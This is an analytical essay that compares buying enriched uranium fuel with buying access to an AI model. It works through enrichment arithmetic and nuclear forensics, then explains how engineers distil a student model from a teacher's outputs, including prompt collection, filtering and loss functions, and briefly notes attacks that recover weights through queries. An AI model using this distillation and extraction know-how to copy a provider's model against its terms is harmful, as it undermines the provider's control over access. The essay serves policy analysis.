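# Whether AI model outputs leak capability in a way enriched uranium does not

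## The comparison between fuel supply and AI services

Nuclear fuel and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both come from a few very expensive facilities, and most countries that want either have to buy it from someone else. A country can buy enriched uranium and run power stations on it for decades without learning how to enrich uranium. Governments and researchers who want to spread the benefits of AI, but not the means of making it, would like a similar arrangement. But customers of an AI service receive outputs, such as text, computer code and designs, which engineers can use to train another AI model.

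### A utility and a ministry

Suppose that a utility buys reactor fuel from abroad, and that a ministry in the same country buys access to an advanced AI model over the internet. After a year the utility has sold a good deal of electricity. It holds some fuel in the reactor, some spent fuel in a cooling pond and perhaps a reserve of fresh fuel. Its engineers understand their reactor better and know no more about enrichment than they did at the start. If the supplier stops delivering, the reactor runs until its fuel gives out, typically within a year or two, and after that the utility needs another seller. (The spent fuel contains plutonium, which is a real complication, but extracting it takes a chemical plant that the utility does not have.)

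After its year of access, the ministry has an archive of every question its staff sent and every answer they received, but not the model itself. It also has whatever staff made from the answers, such as repaired software or draft regulations. If the provider cuts the service, new answers stop at once, but the ministry keeps the archive, which is not depleted by use. Staff can keep reading it and can also train a smaller model on it, even if the contract forbids that.

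Something close to this cut-off happened in Europe in 2026. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how the US company Anthropic opened its Project Glasswing to European organisations on 2 June, giving NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and others access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to shut out every foreign national, and it did not lift the order until 1 July. An agency that had found flaws in its own software during those ten days could still repair them, but it could not use the model to look for more. The comparison with fuel therefore holds up well on dependence. If anything, the AI customer is worse off than a utility, which can stockpile fuel, because the customer cannot get answers in advance to questions it has not yet thought of.

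### Enrichment, and the AI terms that correspond to it

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Anything under 20 percent counts as low-enriched, while weapons use material above 90 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by their slight difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas in a tall cylinder at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links large numbers of them and feeds the product of each stage into the next.

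The same kind of machine can also make weapons material, so its owners guard the design. The three governments behind the enrichment company Urenco have had treaty duties for decades to protect its technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

AI developers closely guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that, together with a model's architecture, determine what it does. During training, software compares the model's predictions with examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides training into two phases. The first, pre-training, uses huge datasets to produce a base model, which developers then train further for particular behaviour, such as following instructions or writing code. Training a leading model takes vast computing power, far more than running it, so whoever obtains the weights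 skips the step that needs the most computing power.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of early 2025, when OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek each announced comparable models and only DeepSeek released the weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell query access, which lets customers such as the ministry above send inputs and receive outputs.

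The AI trade differs from the fuel trade because of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, traced the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that version, as the legal research institute LawAI explains, the student often trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers, and a provider can withhold those probabilities. Toner's present-day definition is looser and covers prompting a model to generate outputs and using them as training data for a different model. Ordinary text, which every customer pays for, is enough for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the methods it describes for hostile distillation also have benign uses.

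### Use, copying and building

"Capability" can refer to three things a recipient might gain, and arguments about leakage go wrong when people confuse them. The recipient may be able to use a model to do work. It may be able to copy the capability into its own model, which keeps working if the supplier leaves. Or it may be able to develop more capable models itself.

The European agencies in June 2026 had use and nothing more. When the order came they had no model to fall back on.

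*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the clearest example of copying without building. It proposes an AI project led by the United States and its allies, with the option of transferring a trained model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in member countries. A licensee could adapt the model and sell access to it at home. It would have a perfect copy, but the weights would not provide the chips, data or engineers needed to build the next model, which the central project would already be developing.

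The ability to build models can also leak on its own. An engineer who knows a training method and changes employers passes on some of that ability without passing on weights or query access. The nuclear precedent is Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield calls perhaps the most important of the Manhattan Project spies, and who gave the Soviet Union knowledge. But knowledge is rarely enough. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points to historical cases in which information about weapons design was not enough to produce a weapon. In AI, what is missing is often computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI computing capacity at roughly a tenth of that of the United States.

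The separation is imperfect, because a copied model that is good at programming and AI research can help build other models. The more of that work a model can do, the weaker the separation, so it will be more reliable for a translation system than for a frontier coding model.

Uranium has no real counterpart to copying. A buyer who wants a second tonne of fuel must either buy it or acquire an enrichment plant to produce it. An AI customer has an option between buying a service and building a model independently, which is to use a model's outputs to copy its capability. The dispute about outputs is over how much capability a customer can copy this way.

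### Where fuel and outputs differ

A reactor uses up its fuel by splitting the uranium-235, so a supplier that knows how much it shipped knows roughly the most the buyer can have. Reading an AI model's answers does not use them up, so a customer can store them, copy them for free and pass them to a third party that never dealt with the supplier. Ten departments that each bought a modest number of answers can also pool them.

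A deeper difference is that fuel carries very little information about the process that made it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, Brazil enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, while Argentina in 2010 revived a plant that uses gaseous diffusion, an older and quite different method. Fuel of the same enrichment does the same job in a reactor whichever method produced it. Measuring a pellet's composition, even to several decimal places, does not show a chemist how to make a centrifuge rotor that survives the speeds involved.

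An output, by contrast, is a sample of the model's own behaviour. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model returns output y when someone sends it input x. This distribution describes everything a customer could observe about the model's answers, and each answer is one draw from it. Suppose an engineer collects many pairs of x and y and trains a second model, with probabilities q(y | x), to make the collected answers as likely as possible. Given enough pairs and a large enough second model, q approaches p for the kinds of input in the collection. For other inputs, the collection doesn't directly determine the second model's answers, which depend on the rest of its training. So outputs do carry the model's capability, one sample at a time, but only for the kinds of input someone has sent. People who fear leakage stress that outputs carry capability, while people who doubt it stress this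 limit.

Outputs can also reveal some of a model's internals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which an attacker can, over time, recover approximate weights or information about the architecture just by sending queries. It also describes distillation through queries as a possible way to recreate a model, but notes that the original model's refusals might keep its most dangerous abilities from passing to the copy.

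Fuel supply and AI services also differ in what an outsider can detect. Afina and Lewis, in Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), stress that weapons materials have measurable signatures and that routine inspections can find the tiniest traces. Just Security, writing about export controls on AI outputs, observes that a person who prompts a public model leaves very little that an outsider could discover independently. The provider may have its own logs, but an inspector cannot collect that evidence at a border.

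The rules of the fuel trade also depend on violations being visible. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe US arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium. A country would have to build an enrichment plant to break that promise. A ministry that breaks a promise not to distil an AI model is harder to spot, because it sends questions and keeps the answers just as an honest customer does.

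### Why shared AI projects depend on the answer

The question has become political as well as commercial because several plans for international control of AI offer countries the benefits of the most powerful systems in return for not building them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single facility under a treaty and argues that states would have strong reasons to join even without access to its internal research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft article under which states would work in good faith to distribute AI's benefits globally. MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, wants even non-members to gain, so that they have less reason to steal model weights or race. The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) goes further and argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not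 win broad support unless access is part of the same deal.

None of this works as intended if delivering the benefits of AI also delivers the technology. Ho and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a body promoting access to advanced AI may find it hard to avoid spreading dangerous systems if the most powerful ones are general-purpose and proliferate easily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists benefit sharing during a halt in development as an open research question.

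A second tension concerns what the recipients want. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three motives for such schemes: economic development, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states that share. A fuel-style arrangement can serve economic development and the sharing states' interests, but it works against self-determination, because a country that seeks self-determination wants the ability that the arrangement withholds.

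### Who compared AI with uranium, and for what purpose

The bargain is modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to a system in which countries accepted inspection in return for civilian nuclear technology. By 2023 prominent figures in AI were calling for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The first critics of the idea included Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, and Afina and Lewis. The literature then grew quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain.

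Sastry and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the uranium comparison. They likened mining and enrichment to making chips and training models. An AI chip resembles a centrifuge, a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and a trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. They used the comparison to argue for tracking chips as governments track nuclear material. They acknowledged its weak point, which is that they found "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights".

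Belfield's comparison is the closest to the fuel trade itself. He likens his allied project to "a central uranium enrichment plant that produces low enriched uranium" and ships it securely to power stations. He uses the comparison to justify oversight. Just as inspectors watch for diverted fuel, an international agency would watch for licensees copying the model or retraining it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

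In his comparison, the weights are what is delivered to the power stations. The licensees then sell outputs to the public, which makes outputs more like electricity than fuel. The contrast is sharpest here, because no amount of electricity helps a customer build a reactor, let alone a centrifuge. Klyman and Piliero discuss fuel deliveries to make a different point, that AI has no "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Hatz co-wrote, likewise finds no obvious AI equivalent of "weapons-grade". Both objections are about misuse by someone who has the system, whereas a customer with entirely peaceful aims can still end up with a copy by distilling the model from its outputs.

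AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy built on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed. Hatz's review offers a good reason to keep the comparison anyway, which is that learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is useful. The fuel trade is a strong candidate for this kind of comparison because it shows which property a benefit-sharing scheme would need and might lack.

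Those who accept that there is a problem disagree about its size and remedy. Supporters of a bill that a US House committee passed unanimously in April 2026 regard the extraction of capabilities through outputs as a threat to national security. Sceptics answer that a model trained on another's outputs acquires the behaviour its makers asked about, which falls well short of the original model's full ability or the means to build a successor. Some would keep query access but check who the customers are and limit what they can collect. Others would give recipients finished results, such as a drug design or a proof, and no access to the model. Advocates of hardware control would rely on controlling chips, because they think a recipient without computing power can do little with what it learns. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think access on any terms leaves a country dependent and without a say in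 safety, so they want mid-sized countries to pool their resources and build frontier models themselves.

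## What enriched uranium gives its recipient

A buyer can learn something about how the supplier made reactor fuel by studying it, but little that would help anyone build an enrichment plant. The simplest version of the contrast with AI, in which the buyer learns nothing, is therefore false. The buyer also gets something more substantial than information, because most of the effort of making bomb-grade uranium has already gone into the fuel.

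### What a laboratory can learn from a sample

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material to work out its history. A laboratory first measures the share of uranium-235, which *New Nuclear Forensics* (Fedchenko, 2015) treats as a direct indicator of the material's intended use. Rarer isotopes provide more information. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, and natural uranium contains almost none of it. Uranium recovered from spent fuel and enriched again can contain up to 0.3 percent uranium-236, so a buyer who finds this isotope knows that recycled material went into the enrichment plant.

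Uranium can also be dated. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a known rate, and chemical purification removes the thorium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the uranium was last purified. Fedchenko reports a confiscated sample with an age of 47.6 years, give or take seven months, which puts its production in May 1962.

Inspectors can work without a piece of fuel by wiping surfaces in and around a plant with cotton cloths and sending the dust to a laboratory. According to the IAEA, its instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. The agency analyses over 400 environmental samples a year on average. It can also examine single particles, which matters because a sample's average enrichment can mislead. In 2012 a European steel company found uranium on imported scrap metal. One piece had an enrichment of 9 percent, an unusual level. When Fedchenko's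 colleagues measured the particles individually, they found a mixture of materials at 0.5, 3.6, 21 and 90 percent.

A sample can even reveal how the uranium was enriched. In Iraq after the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors found extremely depleted uranium that only electromagnetic separation could have produced. This technique, which sorts charged atoms by how sharply they curve in a magnetic field, was apparently no longer used anywhere. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose the programme.

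Telling centrifuge-enriched uranium from uranium enriched by gaseous diffusion, in which a plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, is harder but seems possible. Wood (2008), in *Effects of Separation Processes on Minor Uranium Isotopes in Enrichment Cascades*, modeled uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and becomes concentrated along with it. In the model, fuel enriched to 5 percent from natural uranium contains 0.0457 percent uranium-234 if centrifuges made it and 0.0478 percent if diffusion did. The gap is much wider for recycled uranium enriched to 75 percent, which contains 19.3 percent uranium-236 if centrifuges made it and 16.3 percent if diffusion did. Wood asked for measurements from real plants to check these calculations.

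### Why the measurements stop short of a design

A buyer with a good laboratory can establish the enrichment level, whether the feed was recycled, roughly when the material was last purified and probably which process the plant uses. For ordinary commercial fuel, most of this is in the contract or on the supplier's website. The secret information is in the design of the enrichment machine, and Wood's equations help to explain why a buyer cannot learn it from the uranium.

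The separation factor α measures how strongly one enrichment stage separates an isotope from uranium-238. For a centrifuge, Wood approximates it as

α − 1 ≈ (ΔM / M) × (Mv² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the isotope's difference in mass from uranium-238, M is the molecular weight of the gas, v is the speed of the rotor wall, T is the temperature and R is a constant. The rotor speed is one of the things a would-be builder would like to know. But when an analyst compares uranium-234 with uranium-235, the second bracket is the same for both and cancels. What remains is 4/3, the ratio of the two mass differences, which anyone can work out from a periodic table. Numerical simulations of a centrifuge gave 1.32, and the figure moved by less than 1 percent when the feed rate changed a hundredfold.

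Over a whole plant, the cancellation is not exact. Wood's centrifuge and diffusion fuels differ mainly because a centrifuge stage separates much more strongly, with a factor of 1.6 in the worked example against 1.004 for diffusion. A precise enough measurement might therefore give the buyer some indication of how strong the supplier's stages are. A laboratory that also had the plant's feed and waste could infer more, but a fuel buyer receives only the product. The buyer would also have to know how much uranium-234 was in the feed, which varies from one ore to another, and Fedchenko notes that enrichment erases the ore's isotopic signature.

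Even a known separation factor would not identify the centrifuge. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, modelled several hypothetical machines. One has a one-metre rotor with a wall speed of 485 metres per second, and another has a two-metre rotor with a wall speed of 600 metres per second. With the same ratio of internal flow to feed, both have a separation factor of 1.39, although the second does more than three times as much separative work in a year. The factor of a single early design ranges from 1.26 to 1.48 depending on the feed rate.

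The recipient can learn even less about materials from the isotopes. An aluminium rotor can reach about 350 metres per second, one of maraging steel (a very strong alloy) about 500, and one of carbon fibre well over that. A builder also has to make these rotors, balance them and support them on bearings that last for years. Governments have classified centrifuge research since 1960, and outsiders have learned about these things from sources other than the uranium. Glaser's dimensions for Iran's first machine, for example, a rotor 180 centimetres long and 10.5 centimetres across, draw on photographs and an interview with an Iranian official.

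### The work stored in fuel

So far the contrast is in good shape. It looks much weaker once the question is about effort and not information.

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. As FAS's *Separation Theory* explains, the difficulty is to find a measure that describes the machine and not the gas inside it. A centrifuge full of one pure isotope runs exactly as usual and enriches nothing. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941 by giving each kilogram of material a value that depends only on its composition. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, the value is

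V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

An even mixture of the two isotopes has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the total value that comes out of the plant less the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

Here P, W and F are kilograms of product, tails (the depleted waste) and feed. Four values are enough for the example.

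| Material | Uranium-235 | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.3% | 5.771 |
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 4.869 |
| Reactor fuel | 4% | 2.924 |
| Weapons material | 90% | 1.758 |

Suppose a plant turns natural uranium into one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, leaving tails that contain 0.3 percent. No uranium-235 is lost, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, of which 217.2 kilograms become tails. With unrounded figures, the separative work formula gives 192.9 SWU.

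Now suppose the plant stops at 4 percent. Each kilogram of this fuel takes 9 kilograms of natural uranium and 5.28 SWU. A second plant, again with 0.3 percent tails, needs 24.2 kilograms of it to make one kilogram of 90 percent material. The first plant has already done 128 SWU of work on that fuel, and the second has to do the remaining 65.

The second plant could also save effort by stripping its tails only down to the level of natural uranium. It then needs 27.1 kilograms of fuel, which already contains 143 SWU, and has 50 SWU left to do. The total is still 193 SWU, provided that someone reuses those tails as feed. Glaser describes a Pakistani plant design for Libya that worked roughly like this. Depending on how far the second plant strips its tails, reactor fuel holds between 66 and 74 percent of the work needed for a weapon. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*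 (2005), a report by an expert group, puts the share at six-tenths for 3.5 percent fuel and nine-tenths for the 20 percent material that research reactors use.

These proportions arise because most of the work in enrichment is removing uranium-238. By the time the material reaches 4 percent, 194 of the original 218 kilograms are gone, so the remaining stages have little left to process, even though 4 percent seems far from 90.

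A country that buys reactor fuel buys most of the enrichment that a bomb requires, but not the means to do the rest. In Glaser's simulations, the Libyan design, with 5,832 centrifuges, could make 88.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. Starting with 3.5 percent enriched uranium, 1,896 of those machines could make the same amount, a reduction of about two-thirds. A country without an enrichment plant cannot use this advantage.

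A stock of enriched material also makes crude methods practical. An operator could leave an ordinary fuel plant as it is and run its 3.5 percent enriched uranium through twice more, raising it to 16 percent and then to 91. Starting from natural uranium, this is very wasteful, requiring 930 kilograms of uranium and 387 SWU for each kilogram of 91 percent product. With 90 kilograms of low-enriched uranium already in stock, it requires only 45 SWU. Glaser concludes that governments should keep civilian stocks of enriched uranium gas small. Finished fuel is harder to misuse because its pellets are a solid oxide that someone would first have to turn back into gas.

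The expert group judged that, if cost were no concern, the centrifuges needed to make one bomb's worth of material would fit in a good-sized office conference room, and that starting with enriched uranium would make the job easier still. Imported fuel is a real advantage to a country that already has some centrifuge skill, and inspectors have good reason to track it. But the advantage is physical, since the fuel reduces the separative work left to do, which is calculated from the masses and compositions of the material and doesn't depend on how the machines are built.

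### Plutonium in spent fuel

As a utility uses low-enriched uranium fuel, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. The buyer therefore ends up with plutonium that was not in the delivery.

Plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel is poor weapons material. According to Fedchenko, fuel usually stays in a power reactor for about three years, after which 19 percent or more of its plutonium is plutonium-240. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 7 percent. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously, and the stray neutrons can make a bomb go off too early, which complicates the design but doesn't rule out a weapon. Removing the fuel after only a year would yield better plutonium, so an unusually early refuelling deserves an inspector's attention.

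A reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium by dissolving the intensely radioactive fuel and separating its elements chemically. The expert group described reprocessing as much more widely known than enrichment, with more conventional industrial techniques. Lack of knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle, so preventing extraction depends on someone monitoring the fuel.

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the quantities against the country's records and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. Spent fuel suits this method because it comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. A supplier can also lease the fuel and take it back after use, which removes the plutonium it contains. The expert group listed this as an option, but somebody has to accept the waste, and in 2005 no international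 market existed for spent fuel disposal. Still, a utility that returns an assembly no longer has it, whereas a customer that returns AI outputs can keep copies.

### Partners and sealed machines

EURODIF, a European enterprise that enriched uranium by diffusion, shows that even countries much closer to the supplier than an ordinary customer can receive enriched uranium without the technology to make it. It began with five participating countries: France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Each paid a share of the cost of one plant in France and had a claim on the same share of its output. Only France held the barrier technology. The other countries had so little access to it that, when the time came to replace diffusion with centrifuges, they had no detailed technical assessment of their own and had to rely on the French one.

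Iran invested in EURODIF, an enrichment enterprise, in the 1970s and later got most of its money back. When it built an enrichment plant at home, it used a centrifuge from Pakistan's programme rather than a diffusion barrier from EURODIF.

Urenco began differently, as a partnership between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, each of which had already developed centrifuges. Its know-how later moved to a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company. In 2013 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of this firm, and that it controlled everything secret about the design and manufacture of the centrifuges. The expert group had set out four levels of access a partner might have: full access, the know-how to assemble and maintain machines, the know-how to operate them, or none.

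"Black box" supply gives the plant's operator the third of these. The manufacturer builds and installs the centrifuges as sealed units, and the operator feeds in gas, monitors the plant and collects the product without learning how the machines work inside. Plants in France and the United States received Urenco's technology under intergovernmental agreements written to protect it. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) assessed the approach for a German proposal to put an enrichment plant under multinational control. It described the proposal as one of the less realistic ones, but black boxes as a viable way to use the technology without spreading it.

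But a sealed centrifuge protects know-how much less well than a fuel pellet does, because a government that expelled the supplier's staff would still have the centrifuges and could cut one open. The same worry applies to sealed AI hardware. Even a brief look at a centrifuge can give away parts of its design. The expert group observed that plant owners are reluctant to show inspectors their centrifuges and that inspectorates prefer to keep their staff away from sensitive know-how. Inspectors therefore measure the enrichment in the pipes and collect dust, which reveal misuse of the plant without revealing how the centrifuges work.

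### How centrifuge technology escaped

Urenco's technology did leak, through an employee of a subcontractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined the engineering firm FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology, within a week he visited the advanced enrichment plant at Almelo to become familiar with its centrifuges.

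Accounts of what Khan took away rest partly on inference. The Dutch government sent its parliament a report on the affair on 29 February 1980 (Hansard, 1980). Its investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed any to a foreign power, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history, which describes the published text as heavily censored. But a secret report from July 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed, probably including the 4-M, an advanced design then under development (quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005).

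The centrifuges themselves are better evidence than either report. Glaser traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to early Dutch designs called SNOR and CNOR, and describes its second, the P-2, as a slightly modified version of the German G-2. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says Khan was long thought to have stolen these three designs, and adds the 4-M. The technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*), without anyone along the way reconstructing a centrifuge from uranium.

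Pakistan needed components as well as drawings, and it bought some of them abroad. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague about the supplier, says the Dutch report mentioned the export of 6,500 tubes of a special hard type. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear proliferation, relayed reports that a Dutch trader had sent Pakistan parts for the bottom bearing of a CNOR-type machine in 2001. The trader was acquitted because the government had been too slow to say that the sale was prohibited. If those reports are right, Pakistan was still buying components abroad after having the designs for a quarter of a century.

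Iran's centrifuges later provided both kinds of evidence. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on them, which the United States cited as a sign that Iran was making such material. By 2004 the IAEA had traced at least some of the particles to Pakistan, according to diplomats cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Findings Back Tehran's Denials on Uranium*. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that the agency concluded the following year that the traces on the parts had arrived with imported equipment. The traces helped show where the parts had been, but the centrifuge design was contained in the parts themselves.

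No known centrifuge programme began with somebody analysing the fuel. Britain's response to the Khan affair is consistent with this. Hansard for February 1980 records the prime minister's promise of better security rules and procedures throughout the three-country collaboration. Urenco went on selling enrichment, and by the end of 2012 it had nearly 30 percent of the world market.

### What survives of the contrast

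Enriched uranium fuel reveals a fair amount about its own history, and it arrives partly enriched, so a country with centrifuges could finish the work. Claims that fuel reveals nothing or transfers no capability are therefore too strong. Stored AI outputs are partly similar. They too are worth more to a recipient that already has equipment, because training on them requires chips and, usually, a base model.

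Deliveries of enriched uranium fuel add to the recipient's stock of enriched material but give it no means of enriching more. A second tonne of 4 percent fuel contains about another 5,300 SWU of completed enrichment work, which is a head start toward about 41 kilograms of weapons material. However many tonnes arrive, the buyer learns nothing from them about centrifuge rotors. By contrast, a second million answers from an AI model can widen what a student model learns to do.

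## The case that AI outputs transfer capability

AI developers openly distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, by training the smaller models on much the same text that customers buy. The argument that outputs leak capability starts from this practice.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained why distillation works by treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They wrote that people tend to equate the knowledge with the model's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a model of a different form. On the mapping view, a customer who stores a model's answers is collecting the knowledge itself.

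### How engineers distil a model

An engineer starts by choosing prompts, which cost very little. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) began with 175 examples written by people and had the teacher generate more, ending up with 52,000 different instructions, which the teacher also answered. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gathered 59,029 existing questions, mostly from mathematics competitions, with some science olympiad problems and a Stanford doctoral exam in probability.

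The engineer then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores its responses. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so if the provider shows this reasoning trace, the response includes both the trace and the answer.

Most of the skill in training on model outputs is in filtering them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. Simple rules can check many answers in mathematics and code. For some of the others, another model compared the response with a known solution. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

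Muennighoff and colleagues filtered much harder. They removed badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two existing models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. The selection seems to have mattered a great deal. On a 30-question mathematics exam, a student trained on the chosen 1,000 scored 50 percent, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7. Training on the whole collection gave 53.3 percent and took 394 hours of processor time instead of 7. (One question on this exam is worth 3.3 points, so the difference between 50 and 53.3 is a single question.)

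The student model can also be used to filter the teacher's outputs. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) tested this with teachers whose weights are secret. The teacher wrote several candidate solutions, and the engineers kept the one the student already gave the highest probability. This added about 4 points on average over ordinary distillation. A student apparently learns more easily from text that resembles its own. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reviews evidence that a teacher's traces have to suit the student, so the best model on the market is not always the best teacher. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried traces from Claude 3.7, the student did worse than with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

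Training is the simplest part. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the teacher's answers, software adjusts the student's weights so that the student is more likely to produce that token after the ones before it. Muennighoff and colleagues went through their 1,000 examples five times, which took just 315 updates to the weights.

### What the student learns to match

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues did this with an adjustable temperature T:

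pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i. With T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out, so that unlikely tokens have more influence on training. The student's probabilities qᵢ(T) come from its own logits in the same way, and training reduces the loss

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) ln qᵢ(T)

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² matters when an engineer combines this loss with an ordinary one for correct answers. Without it, raising the temperature would shrink the influence of the teacher's probabilities.

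Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Tanzania is" and the models can choose among only three tokens, treating each place name as one.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 4 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Dar es Salaam | 2 | 0.119 | 0.260 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| soup | −2 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

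The teacher favours the right answer, Dodoma, and gives some probability to Dar es Salaam, the former capital. The student favours Dar es Salaam over Dodoma. At a temperature of 2, the sum in the loss is 1.07, and it would fall to 0.71 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training changes each logit in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that answer, so it raises Dodoma's logit and lowers the other two, all by different amounts.

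From a single prompt, the student has learned the right answer and also that "Dar es Salaam" is a far more reasonable mistake than "soup". Hinton and colleagues thought the relative probabilities of wrong answers were especially valuable because they show how a model generalises. In their example, a good model is much more likely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

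Customers usually get text without the probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed how to manage without them in machine translation. They had the teacher translate each sentence, then trained the student as if the teacher's translation were the correct one. The loss is

L = −Σⱼ ln q(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yⱼ is the j-th token of the teacher's answer. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher in place of a human writer. If the teacher answers "Dodoma", the loss in the example is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The student learns that Dodoma is right but nothing about how the two wrong answers compare. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) points out that training on the teacher's single most likely answer is the limiting case of the earlier method as the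 temperature falls to zero.

A provider that withholds the probabilities can still leak them, because a customer can ask the same question many times. If the teacher picks its answers at random according to its T = 1 probabilities, a thousand requests will return Dodoma about 879 times, Dar es Salaam 119 times and soup twice. The average loss over those answers is 1.29, the same as the loss calculated from the teacher's full probabilities at that temperature. Kim and Rush noted the general version, that the full loss is an average over the teacher's own samples. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same target as training on the probabilities, though it takes many more queries to learn about rare tokens.

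Training a student model only on a teacher model's text is sometimes no disadvantage. In Kim and Rush's experiments on English-to-German translation, student models learned more from the teacher's sentences than from its word-by-word probabilities. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher and translated almost as well.

### From Alpaca to reasoning models

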